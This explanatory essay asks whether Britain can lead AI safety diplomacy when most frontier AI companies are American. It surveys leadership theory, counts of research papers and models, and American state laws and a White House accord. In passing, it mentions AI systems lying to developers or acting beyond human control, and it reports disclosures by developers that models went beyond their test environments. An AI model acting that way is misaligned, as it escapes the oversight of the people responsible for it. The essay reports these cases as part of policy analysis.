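# Can the UK lead on AI safety diplomacy when most frontier AI companies are American?

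## What it would mean for Britain to lead on AI safety diplomacy

Since 2023, British governments of both main parties have said they want Britain to lead AI safety diplomacy. But most companies building the most advanced AI are American, as is much of the most influential research. Some people conclude that Britain can do little more than host talks while other countries make the decisions. Others answer that expertise and the ability to bring governments together matter more than building the technology. The two sides disagree partly because "lead" can mean several things.

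### Frontier AI and the diplomacy around it

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the few companies that build them. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind the chatbot ChatGPT, can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, whereas older systems did one job, such as playing Go or recommending videos. The term became common in policy debates in 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, connects it with an argument over whether governments should regulate the models themselves as well as their uses. The compute (specialised chips and data centres) needed for the most capable models was growing about fourfold a year, so governments could focus on a handful of the riskiest models and leave most AI companies alone. Critics objected that this would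 centralise power and draw effort towards speculative dangers, but the term remained in use.

Four American developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft) formed an industry body for frontier AI in 2023. China has frontier developers too, and *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) describes advanced AI as the work of just a few companies in the United States and China. Britain's best-known AI company, DeepMind, began in London in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2014.

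AI safety diplomacy is governments' work with each other and with AI companies to agree on how to measure and limit severe risks from advanced AI. Shortly before the first AI safety summit, O'Sullivan (2023), in *AI Safety Summit*, named the two worries behind this work: that people might misuse the most powerful systems, for instance to design bioweapons, and that the systems might act outside human control. Rival states have some common ground because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) put it, nobody wants a terrorist to be able to make a bioweapon easily, or a powerful AI system to lie to its developers, whichever country the model comes from.

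AI safety diplomacy ranges from modest work, such as commissioning joint scientific reports and comparing testing methods, to very ambitious agreements under which governments would limit the training of new models and check one another's compliance. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, proposes that states begin by telling each other where their large data centres are and what their unreleased systems can do. This would prepare for later inspections and help each state judge whether a rival was close to building something catastrophic. The paper gives priority to talks between the United States and China, the two dominant developers, which counts against the hope that a third country will lead.

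In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said he wanted to make Britain "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". That November his government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 29 signatories, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration. The government also founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the first state body for testing frontier models. In 2025, under a Labour government, policy shifted from safety towards security. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the statement of that year's Paris summit, and ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (Rachovitsa, 2025, *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*). Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. By September he was offering Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement through the G20, the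 group of large economies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he named the intended agreement the Manchester Compact (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The G20 summit is due to take place in Manchester in November 2027 (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*).

### Three ways to lead

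The political scientist Oran Young (1991), in *Political leadership and regime formation*, argued that the success of attempts to create international institutions depends partly on three forms of leadership. Structural leadership means turning resources such as companies, markets or money into bargaining leverage. Entrepreneurial leadership means setting the agenda, drafting texts and brokering deals. Intellectual leadership means supplying the ideas and evidence that others use to understand the problem.

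Repairing damp walls in a block of flats could involve all three kinds of leadership. A landlord who owns half the flats has structural leadership and can insist on a repair, because nobody can pay for it without the landlord's share. A neighbour with one flat and no money to spare may show entrepreneurial leadership by drafting a plan that splits the bill by floor, taking it door to door, and changing it until everyone signs. A retired surveyor might provide intellectual leadership by showing the residents that the water is coming from a cracked gutter and the roof is sound, so that they bargain over a different and cheaper repair.

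Young applied his scheme to individual people, whom he wanted to bring back into the study of international affairs. *Environmental leaders and pioneers* (Liefferink and Wurzel, 2016) applies much the same scheme to states, with "cognitive" in place of "intellectual". Its cases come from European environmental policy. In the 1980s Germany wanted cars in the European Community to have catalytic converters and run on unleaded petrol. France, Italy and Britain fiercely opposed this, but Germany had both the largest car industry and the largest car market, and it got its way. Denmark lacked that economic weight but still shaped European environmental policy far more than its size would suggest, mostly by working on the agenda early, while discussions were still informal. Liefferink and Wurzel add that a country like Denmark could not have won the fight over clean cars, or would have needed much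 longer. Optimists about Britain's influence on AI can therefore cite Denmark's record, though the dispute over cars supports the sceptics.

The forms of leadership also work at different speeds. Young thought that intellectual leadership was slow, since new ideas have to overcome policymakers' settled views, and that it was hard to work out a coherent system of thought during a fast negotiation. That could be a handicap in a field where the technology changes from month to month.

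### Hosting, being first and being obeyed

A country can hold a summit without leading anyone. Convening power here means the ability to get the important parties to attend, and to shape what they discuss and sign. The World Bank, which has studied its own record as a convener, defines it by results, as the ability to "catalyze collective action", and treats it as a means to an end. *The world needs better convening that fosters collective action*, which the evaluators wrote for Brookings, observes that many organisations can put on a conference but fewer can do it in a way that leads to change. The Bank did better where it had clear objectives, expertise and enough money, and where it continued the work for years after the event.

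Liefferink and Wurzel distinguish a "pioneer", a state that moves ahead of others without caring who follows, from a "leader", which sets out to bring others along. Britain was the first country to set up a state institute for testing frontier models, which by itself makes it a pioneer. Rachovitsa counts seven more such institutes in the two years after Britain's. That is closer to leadership, though some of those governments might have set one up anyway.

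Leading also does not require obedience from others. CEPA, an American think tank, makes a strong case for the British institute in *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, while conceding that the institute cannot impose decisions on governments or companies. But most scholars of leadership, Liefferink and Wurzel report, treat it as distinct from power, though connected with it. A state may have a great deal of power over an industry and never try to bring other countries to an agreement.

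Liefferink and Wurzel also describe a "symbolic leader", a state with high ambitions abroad and low ones at home, whose leadership is mostly for show. Critics have made a similar criticism of Britain. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025.

Young remarks that leaders can affect when an agreement is reached and what it contains, as well as whether there is one. On this basis, Britain leads on AI safety if other governments or companies take action on severe risks that they would otherwise have taken later, differently or not at all, and if British bargaining, drafting or evidence is a substantial part of the reason.

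### The constraint argument

The case against British leadership has four steps:

1. Most frontier AI companies, and most of the leading research, are American.
2. To lead on the rules for a technology, a state must be able to influence those who make it.
3. That influence comes mainly from hosting the makers or from matching their output.
4. So Britain, which does neither on the American scale, cannot lead.

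Premise 2 rests on the idea that an AI agreement reduces risk only as far as it changes the conduct of the few developers whose models carry that risk. If a hundred countries without a frontier company signed a treaty on testing and the developers ignored it, the danger would not change. People who draft AI treaties tend to reason this way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty whose governing council would begin with two members, the United States and China. Other states might join later if they have significant power or "specific leverage over AI development".

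The reason for premise 3 is partly legal. A government can pass laws that bind a company on its own territory while the company is still building a model, whereas a foreign government usually deals with the model only after it is finished. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer and so "cannot regulate at the point of model creation". More broadly, "middle power" is a disputed term for influential states other than the United States and China. A state that matched the frontier developers' models would also have something to trade, since it could offer to hold back its own models if others held back theirs. Ritchie and colleagues regard Britain as a global leader in coordinating AI safety efforts but judge its leverage to be limited because, in their view, it lacks America's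 direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets, and China's economic weight and technological dynamism.

If influence comes "mainly" from hosting frontier AI companies or matching them, some of it comes from other sources, and the conclusion follows only if those sources provide too little influence to lead with. In Young's terms, premises 1 to 3 show that Britain is short of structural leadership. To show that Britain cannot lead, the argument needs a further premise that entrepreneurial and intellectual leadership achieve little without structural leadership.

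### The reply

Defenders of the British ambition can accept that the companies are mostly American, and that a leader must be able to influence them. They reject premise 3:

1. To lead on the rules for a technology, a state must be able to influence those who make it.
2. Convening power gives such influence, and so does expertise that governments and companies want and cannot easily find elsewhere.
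3. Britain has both.
4. So Britain can lead, even though most of the makers are in another country.

The convening half of this role was proposed before ChatGPT existed. In 2018 a House of Lords committee heard how little Britain was investing in AI compared with the United States and China, and said that the country should define "a realistic role for itself". One role it proposed was international convener, beginning with a summit in London. A convener chooses the guests and the subject, and usually writes the first draft. It can also make commitments easier to secure, since a company that would lose ground by accepting a restriction alone may accept it if its competitors do too. A country without a leading AI company of its own may even have an advantage in this role, which is presumably the appeal of the phrase "honest broker".

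The case for British leadership based on expertise depends on pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its developer releases it. According to CEPA, governments do not want to depend on the companies' own claims or on classified American assessments, and the companies gain from testers who have national security information that no private laboratory holds. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *'Dangerous' Mythos Is Showcasing London's AI Skills*, goes further than most and argues that Britain is better placed than the United States to oversee AI.

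The obvious objection is that British testers can examine American models only while somebody in America lets them. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* warns of a world in which Washington can withdraw British access to frontier AI at a few hours' notice. If that is right, premise 3 still applies indirectly, because British expertise depends on access, and access depends on the country that hosts the developers. Several writers who want more British influence recommend getting more leverage. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) makes that the first priority, and Cavanaugh and Singer hope that British firms in specialised chips and scientific models will give the country something to offer in return for American and Chinese capabilities. These writers are recommending that Britain acquire structural leadership, which concedes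 part of the constraint argument.

### What would count as evidence

How much leverage a country needs to lead depends on how far the parties' interests conflict. When everyone wants the same thing, such as keeping bioweapons from terrorists, the hard part is measuring the danger and agreeing on a common method, and a good broker with good evidence may be enough. But somebody probably has to apply pressure if safety would mean a company or country losing its lead over a rival. Success on the first kind of problem is therefore weak evidence that a country can lead on the second.

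The World Bank's evaluation *The World's Bank* (2020) distinguishes three levels of success in convening, which suit this case well. In shared understanding, the parties change their attitudes; in shared solutions, they change their policies or standards; and in shared implementation, they carry out what they agreed. On AI safety, a scientific report that many governments accept would belong to the first level, and a common standard for testing to the second. If a developer delayed or repaired a model because of that standard, that would belong to the third. A sceptic can accept that Britain has built shared understanding and still say that it has never led on anything that required sacrifice.

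The constraint argument would be stronger if British influence proved to depend on American consent. For example, companies might close their models to British testers when the US government objects, or summit texts might lose whatever the White House dislikes. Changes in Britain's own policy also count as evidence, and Rachovitsa reads the 2025 shift as an alignment with new American priorities. An agreement between the United States and China in which Britain had no part would be stronger evidence than any of these. The argument would be weaker if there were a clear case of a frontier developer accepting a real disadvantage because of British testing or brokering, when its own government had not asked it to. Earlier technologies would also be relevant if countries without the dominant industry wrote rules that the dominant countries then followed.

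The best evidence that Britain can lead would be commitments and access that outlast a change of government in Washington. The strongest evidence against it would be a run of well-attended meetings after which the developers behaved as they had already planned to. These outcomes can be hard to tell apart. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, which Britain co-chaired, leading developers promised to adopt frameworks for keeping their models' risks tolerable. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks, as Ritchie and colleagues note, and the promise drew on them. The promise may have changed very little for those three companies, so the credit due to the summit depends mostly on whether the other signatories would have written frameworks without it.

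## How much of frontier AI is American, and how much is British

The constraint argument starts from the claim that most frontier AI companies, and most of the leading research, are American. Since 2023, the evidence about companies and the evidence about research have diverged. Companies are fairly easy to assign to a country, with one large exception in London. Research is harder to assign because the result depends almost entirely on how one counts papers, and ministers, critics and publishers have counted them differently.

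### The figures people used in 2023

In March 2023 Zeta Alpha, which makes a search tool for research papers, published a list of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022. Zavrel (2023) explains in *Must read* that the team gathered candidates from two databases, ranked them by Google Scholar citations, and recorded where the authors worked. Verdict, a technology news site, gives national totals of 68 papers for the United States, 27 for China and 16 for Britain.

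These three numbers add up to 111, even without other countries, because a paper with authors at several institutions counts once for each of them. A paper by a researcher in London and a colleague in California, for example, counts once for Britain and once for the United States. The American figure means that 68 of the hundred papers had at least one author at an American institution, but it doesn't measure how much of the work that author did. The American total was higher in 2020, at 78, according to RTInsights' *Top 100 Most Cited AI Papers Signal Industry Direction* (2023).

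Zavrel called Britain "clearly the strongest player outside of the US and China", but 11 of Britain's 16 papers came from Google's DeepMind.

Paul Nightingale, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, and James Phillips, a former science adviser in Downing Street, made the same point more sharply in a paper called *Is the UK a world leader in science?* They looked at the 100 most-cited AI papers for 2020, 2021 and 2022. According to Times Higher Education's *UK science ‘smashed‘ by US and China in priority areas* (2023), the United States had 71% of the total, China 11% and Britain nearly 8%. With DeepMind's papers removed, the British figure fell from 7.84% to 1.86%, which put Britain well behind France (4.9%) and Germany (4.2%) and close to Australia (2.1%). Times Higher Education describes these percentages as shares of authors. Verdict describes them as shares of citations,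 and so does a newspaper column of the time, Today in the Markets' *World-leading?*

On either description, about three quarters of the British share came from DeepMind. Removing its papers cuts the share of 7.84% by 5.98 percentage points, or 76%. (If Nightingale and Phillips also took DeepMind's papers out of the world total before recalculating, the figure is 78%.) Zavrel's figures are a little lower, with DeepMind producing 69% of the British papers in 2022 and 60% in the earlier years. Part of the gap may come from the weight of a few very highly cited papers. DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, came top of Zeta Alpha's lists for 2021 and 2022. The 2021 paper had 8,965 citations, nearly twice as many as the next paper.

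These lists are an awkward guide to frontier AI because some of the credit they give Britain is for a different kind of AI. AlphaFold was a great scientific achievement, but it does only one job, and governments are worried about general-purpose models.

Three months after the paper appeared, the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague cited it in *A New National Purpose* (2023), a joint report for Blair's institute. They used it to support their warning that British AI was "overly dependent on a single US-owned and funded entity". The report is not independent support for the finding, because Phillips helped to write both; the report's title page lists Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues.

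Excluding DeepMind is a fair way to test how fragile the British position was. Nightingale called the company "a single point of failure". But the calculation underestimates what Britain would have had without DeepMind, because some of its researchers would presumably have been writing papers at British universities instead. Richard Jones, a physicist and innovation scholar at Manchester, objected in the same newspaper column that the analysis undervalues the breadth of British research, adding that "you don't need to invent everything in order to benefit from it".

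### How the method of counting changes the answer

Different countries can rank first on the same set of papers, depending on the measure. Suppose the world publishes 20 AI papers in a year, and five become highly cited. Researchers in country A write ten without foreign co-authors, including two of the highly cited ones. Researchers in country B write six on the same basis, including one that is highly cited. Researchers in country C write only one without foreign co-authors, and it is not highly cited. B and C write the remaining three together, with half the authors from each country, and two of these are highly cited.

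| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers, whole counting | 10 | 9 | 4 | 23 |
| All papers, fractional counting | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Highly cited papers, whole counting | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Highly cited papers, fractional counting | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Share of the world's highly cited papers (fractional) | 40% | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Rate: highly cited papers as a share of the country's own (whole) | 20% | 33% | 50% | |

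Whole counting gives every country on a paper full credit, so the country totals add up to more than the number of papers. Fractional counting splits the credit among the countries, so the totals add up to the number of papers. Country A publishes the most by either method. Country B has the largest number of highly cited papers under whole counting but ties with Country A under fractional counting. Country C has the highest rate of highly cited papers, but it has published very few papers.

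Half of country C's AI papers are highly cited, but that doesn't mean C writes half of the world's highly cited AI papers. Its authors appear on two of those five papers, and they did about one paper's worth of the work.

Something very like this mistake happened in Britain in July 2026. The academic publisher Elsevier found that 26.7% of British AI papers from 2015 to 2024 ranked among the world's most-cited tenth, against 18.2% of AI papers globally. That is a rate. Yet Times Higher Education's *Collaborate globally to retain strength in AI research, UK urged* (2026) opens by telling readers that Britain produces more than a quarter of highly cited papers in the field, and quotes an Elsevier vice-president to the same effect. (The global rate can be above 10% presumably because Elsevier compares AI papers with papers in every field, and AI papers attract more citations than most.)

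Elsevier's other numbers allow a rough estimate of Britain's real share of highly cited AI papers. Britain published 4.6% of the world's AI papers in 2024, and its rate of highly cited papers is about one and a half times the global rate, so its share should be roughly 7%. Using its 2015 share of output, 5.9%, gives nearly 9%. Either is a good result for a country with less than 1% of the world's population, but far below a quarter.

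The same pattern appeared across all fields of research in 2022. The UK government's *International comparison of the UK research base, 2025* (2025) ranks Britain first among comparable countries for citations per paper, adjusted for field, but third for its share of highly cited papers, with 12%. Britain also does more than half of its research with foreign partners, which helps it under whole counting, as it helped country C.

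Elsevier also found that policy documents cite 5.5% of British AI papers, compared with 2.1% of AI papers worldwide. This finding bears more directly on diplomacy because it is a measure of what Young called intellectual leadership, which a count of patents or models is not. But it is only weak evidence of influence abroad, since some of those documents must come from the British government itself.

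### Who leads in published research now

On the sheer number of papers, China has overtaken everyone. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, applied fractional counting to OpenAlex, an open database of academic work, and found these shares of the world's AI publications:

| | 2000 | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.9% | 17.0% | 35.9% |
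| European Union (27 members, without Britain) | 29.5% | 23.2% | 12.4% |
| United States | 27.6% | 15.6% | 12.0% |
| India | 1.1% | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| Britain | 8.0% | 4.3% | 2.7% |

The figures for 2025 are provisional because databases take time to index new papers. Elsevier counted more than five times as many British AI papers in 2024 as in 2015, but Britain's share fell because world output grew nearly sevenfold.

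Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual statistical survey of AI, the AI Index, also supports the broad picture. It attributes 17.8% of AI publications in 2024 to China and 7.3% to the United States. These shares look much lower than Hung's because Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39% of the papers. Among the papers it could place, China has about 29% and the United States 12%.

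The United States does better when only the most-cited papers are counted. In Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, American institutions appear on 46 and Chinese ones on 41. In 2021 the numbers were 64 and 33. Hong Kong, which the list counts separately from China, has 15 papers in the 2024 list, Australia 14 and Britain 9.

Britain's 9 papers in Stanford HAI's list can't be compared directly with its 16 in Zeta Alpha's to show a loss of seven. Both lists use whole counting, but Stanford HAI takes its citations from OpenAlex, and for 2022 it credits the United States with 58 papers where Zeta Alpha had 68. Small differences between the lists may therefore not be meaningful. Recent lists also change as citations accumulate. Even so, Britain ranks behind Hong Kong and Australia, so it no longer looks like the clear leader among countries other than the United States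 and China.

Below the top hundred, the sources disagree. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research*, from a data project at Georgetown University, finds American authors on 36% of the most-cited tenth of AI articles, Chinese authors on 31% and European authors on 19%. Hung credits China with about 48% of high-impact publications in 2025 and the United States with 13% or 14%. Different methods explain some of the disagreement. The Observatory gives full credit to every country on a paper and counts only articles in English, while Hung divides the credit and reports a single recent year in which China's output was at its peak.

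Differences in method do not so easily explain the conflicting figures for citations per paper. For 2019 to 2024, the Emerging Technology Observatory reports an average of 33.9 for American articles and 22.3 for Chinese ones. Hung finds that China passed the United States in about 2018 or 2019, and that by 2025 the Chinese average was about 38 and the American about 15. An average of 38 would be extraordinary for papers published only a few months earlier. Hung's figures on volume, which other counts broadly confirm, seem much more reliable than those on impact, and the two countries are probably closer in the quality of their AI papers than either source suggests.

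The Observatory finds that American researchers lead Chinese researchers by more in AI safety than in language processing, although safety is a tiny part of what either country publishes. China's enormous output leans towards robotics and, above all, computer vision. The American lead in safety matters for diplomacy because safety research supplies much of what diplomats would negotiate about.

British governments tend to prefer rankings when describing the country's position in AI. In November 2023 Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, claimed that Britain was among the top three nations in the world for AI. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that is critical of the industry, replied that this "best of the rest" status rested on fairly narrow measures, such as the number of start-ups and citations. More recently, the UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* ranked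 the country fourth in the world for AI research quality. A later report in the Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* series calls British performance at the highest levels "underwhelming". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a ranking doesn't show how far apart countries are. In Stanford HAI's top hundred, the third-placed country has 26 fewer papers than the second, and Britain has six fewer than the third.

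Among institutions, Stanford University and Google led that list with seven papers each, followed by the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Microsoft with five each. Two years earlier, in Zeta Alpha's list for 2022, Google had 22 papers, Meta 16 and Microsoft 8.

Stanford HAI's own series shows the same decline, though the two lists are not strictly comparable. Papers written purely by industry fell from 19 of the top hundred in 2022 to six in 2024. Companies kept building nearly all of the important models over the same period, but they have become more secretive. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as the size of their largest models.

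The published record is therefore a worse guide to frontier research than it was when the 2023 arguments began. Hung suggests that this explains part of the American decline, since leading researchers have moved from universities to company laboratories whose work is less likely to reach an academic database. If so, the paper counts understate American research. They would also understate any research that DeepMind's staff in London now leave unpublished.

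### Models, money and chips

In 2025 the United States released 50 notable AI models, China 30 and South Korea 5, according to Stanford HAI. Britain released one, as did France, Canada and Hong Kong. The counts come from a list kept by Epoch AI, a research group, which selects models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. Stanford HAI's web page for the chapter containing these figures gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China, perhaps because Epoch AI keeps adding models to its list, but the ratio is almost the same.

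Fifty out of 95 is just over half, so "most" is barely true on this measure. The American position looks stronger company by company. OpenAI released 19 notable models, Google 12, Anthropic 7 and Elon Musk's xAI 5, a total of 43 from four firms. In China, Alibaba released 11 and DeepSeek 4. None of the twenty organisations that Stanford HAI lists for 2025 is British. From 2014 to 2025, the University of Oxford is the only British organisation in the top twenty, with 17 models to Google's 191.

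"Notable" is also a looser category than "frontier". The list includes models from the University of Illinois and Hong Kong Polytechnic University, which nobody would expect to take part in a negotiation on catastrophic risk. American models have generally used more computing power than Chinese ones, although Stanford HAI cautions that the comparison is uncertain for recent years because American companies have stopped reporting their figures. China is the nearest rival to the United States in frontier AI, and the two countries are closer in performance than these counts suggest. Quartz, summarising the AI Index, reported that in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led its best Chinese competitor by 2.7 percentage points.

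Investment is far more lopsided. American companies attracted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026). Quartz gives $12.4 billion for China but warns that this greatly understates the total, since government funds also invest in AI. *Why the UK and Europe Have Yet to Produce a Frontier AI* (Roupakia, 2026) cites the AI Index's figure of $4.5 billion for Britain, about 1.6% of the American total.

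City AM's *Barclays names Fractile and Isomorphic Labs among UK's top AI startups* reports a higher figure, with British AI firms raising £8.3 billion, or roughly $11 billion, in 2025. The figures probably differ because the sources define an AI company differently. Even on the higher figure, American firms raised about 26 times as much.

A British government seems unlikely to close that gap with public money. Even the American government has not tried to match its private sector. Stanford HAI puts federal spending on AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion in total from 2013 to 2024, about 7% of what private investors spent in 2025 alone.

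Most of this money buys compute, which is highly concentrated. By one report, five American firms hold about 70% of the world's AI compute. Roupakia, drawing on work by Negele and colleagues, puts the United States' share at about 75% and Europe's at about 5%. The two estimates may not measure the same thing, since an American company can put its chips in a Norwegian data centre, but both show a similarly large American lead.

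American companies also design most of the world's AI chips. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had about as much computing power as 17 million of Nvidia's H100 processors, a standard chip for training large models. Nvidia designed chips amounting to over 60% of this capacity, and Google and Amazon account for much of the rest. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. American dominance of compute therefore depends on factories that are mostly outside the United States, although TSMC began operating an American expansion in 2025.

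Data centre counts make Britain's computing power look greater than it is and deserve little weight. Stanford HAI counts 523 data centres in Britain, 449 in China, 529 in Germany and 5,427 in the United States, but nobody believes that Britain has more computing power than China. Stanford HAI points out that the counts ignore the size of the buildings, so a regional bank's server room counts as much as a campus that trains frontier models.

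In 2023, Blair and Hague reported that Britain had 1.3% of the combined power of the world's 500 leading supercomputers, less than Finland or Italy. They wrote that, under the plans of the time, the British state would have about as much compute in 2026 as OpenAI had needed to train GPT-4 in 2022, and would have to spread it across many uses. Private companies in Britain can rent more, but a government that wanted to build its own frontier model would start several years behind.

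### Whether Google DeepMind is British

Most of the British numbers above depend on one company, DeepMind. Google bought it for £400 million. DeepMind, founded by Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, kept a fairly separate identity for some time. In April 2023 Google's parent company, Alphabet, merged it with Google Brain, the group's other AI research team. The combined Google DeepMind builds Gemini, one of the leading general-purpose models.

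Statisticians disagree about how to classify DeepMind. Science|Business' *Google’s DeepMind leads European scoreboard in AI citations* (2024) counts it as European because it is in London, and finds that it collected more citations between 2020 and 2024 than the next seven European institutions combined. Stanford HAI puts DeepMind's work under Google when it ranks organisations. Its national count assigns a model to a country if at least one of the accompanying paper's authors works at an institution there, which ought to favour Britain. Yet Britain has one notable model for 2025 and Google has twelve, so at least eleven of Google's models were not counted as British.

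The 2023 merger of DeepMind and Google Brain made it harder to measure the American and British shares of frontier AI. Before then, a "DeepMind" affiliation on a paper usually meant that the author worked in London. "Google DeepMind" also covers the former Google Brain, whose main base was in California, so anyone repeating Nightingale and Phillips's calculation would now have to check where each author works.

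There is a reasonable case for calling DeepMind British, regardless of who owns its shares. It started in London, still has its headquarters there, and trains people who go on to other British employers, including the government. It also produces British companies such as Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs and was a DeepMind project before it became a separate business in 2021.

The argument against counting DeepMind as British is that Google controls it. Google pays for the research, designs the chips it runs on, and can choose what to release and where to employ people. Google's financial resources also far exceed what the British state has put into the field. The £100 million the government gave its AI taskforce at its launch in 2023 was less than a tenth of DeepMind's annual budget, Verdict reported.

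The second set of facts matters more for the constraint argument, which is about influence over the companies that make frontier AI. A company's owners and senior managers decide whether to delay a model or accept a costly safeguard. Hosting the laboratory still gives Britain benefits such as informal contact with senior researchers and some legal hold over work done in London, so it would be odd to treat Britain like a country with no frontier developer. If a middle power is a state without a frontier developer, it is unclear whether Britain qualifies.

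The most generous count would credit Britain with all twelve notable models that Google released in 2025, including the work done in California. Britain would then have 12 or 13 models, compared with 30 for China and about 38 for the United States. This would greatly improve Britain's standing, making it clearly third in the world. American companies would still lead, and the money and most of the compute would be where they are now.

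The first half of the premise therefore holds, because most of the leading frontier companies are American whether DeepMind is counted as American or British. The US also controls a larger share of investment and compute than of models. But China has several serious developers and performs nearly as well.

The second half, about research, was fair in 2023 but is now out of date for published work. China publishes about three times as many AI papers as the United States. American institutions still narrowly lead in the top hundred papers, but they appear on fewer than half of them. American research may well be further ahead in what companies do not publish, and nobody outside those companies can measure that.

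The correction does little to help Britain. The constraint argument depends much more on the claim about companies than on the claim about papers, because the aim was to influence those who build the models. Most of the research that has moved away from the United States has gone to China. A British negotiator in 2026 has to deal with the United States, which is home to most of the frontier companies, and China, which produces more than a third of the papers. Britain contributes between 3% and 9% of the research, depending on the counting method.

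## What American control of the companies lets Washington do and London not

The concentration of frontier AI companies in the United States limits British diplomacy only if it gives Washington some power that London lacks. That power could be the authority to compel companies, which a government has over those on its own soil and, to a lesser extent, those that need its market. Washington could also have leverage because Britain relies on the United States for investment, defence and much of the technology itself. A British government may therefore avoid positions that Washington dislikes, even when it is legally free to take them.

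Readers can check a government's legal authority over AI companies by reading its laws. The effects of depending on an ally are harder to document, because governments rarely announce that they have dropped a policy to please one.

### Authority over the developers

The country that hosts an AI developer can step in before a model is finished, which a customer country usually cannot do. The host country can demand documents, send inspectors, order tests or, in an extreme case, stop the work.

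That difference matters more as the technology advances. In November 2026 Burnham warned that AI development might soon involve little or no human work. The Prime Minister's Office said AI could then improve itself in ways that nobody fully understands. This would happen inside a developer's data centres, perhaps months before the developer had anything to sell. Banning the resulting model in Britain would not remove the danger.

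American states have started to use their authority. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

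In 2025, major technology companies backed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which was part of a budget bill in Congress. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reported.

Illinois complicates the constraint argument. None of the leading developers has its headquarters there, and the state has fewer than 13 million people, against Britain's 69 million or so. Yet it has an audit law, while Britain has no law on frontier AI. So a government doesn't strictly need to host the companies or have a huge market to pass such a law. But an American company would find it very hard to withdraw from Illinois while serving the other 49 states. Washington also can't impose tariffs on Illinois, as it can on Britain.

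### What the White House obtained

The federal government has so far preferred promises to laws. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during and after training. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an outside auditor should check them independently. An independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. The signatories also agreed to prevent their models from hacking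 into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed cases in which models had gone beyond their test environments.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company has until 31 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor, with no penalty for being late. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

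The accord is not law. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding", and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up its terms as "police yourselves". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start".

The government with the most authority over frontier AI chose not to use that authority. In legal form, the accord resembles the promises that Britain helped to get two years earlier, from more companies, at the 2024 Seoul summit. There, 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay within them, and decide in advance what to do if they could not.

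Companies probably still have more reason to keep a promise to an American president than one to the British government, because the United States can turn the promise into law for the whole company. The accord mentions possible later laws or regulations, so a signatory that ignores its commitments risks stricter rules. If a company broke its Seoul promises, Britain could legislate only for what the company did in Britain or sold there. The difference should be easier to judge in January 2027. If all six companies have hired serious auditors by then, the White House will have achieved within weeks, through an informal request, what British ministers have discussed for years.

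American authority also has limits. None of the six signatories is Chinese. Washington cannot order Chinese companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek to hire an auditor, though it can restrict the chips they buy.

### How the European Union uses its market

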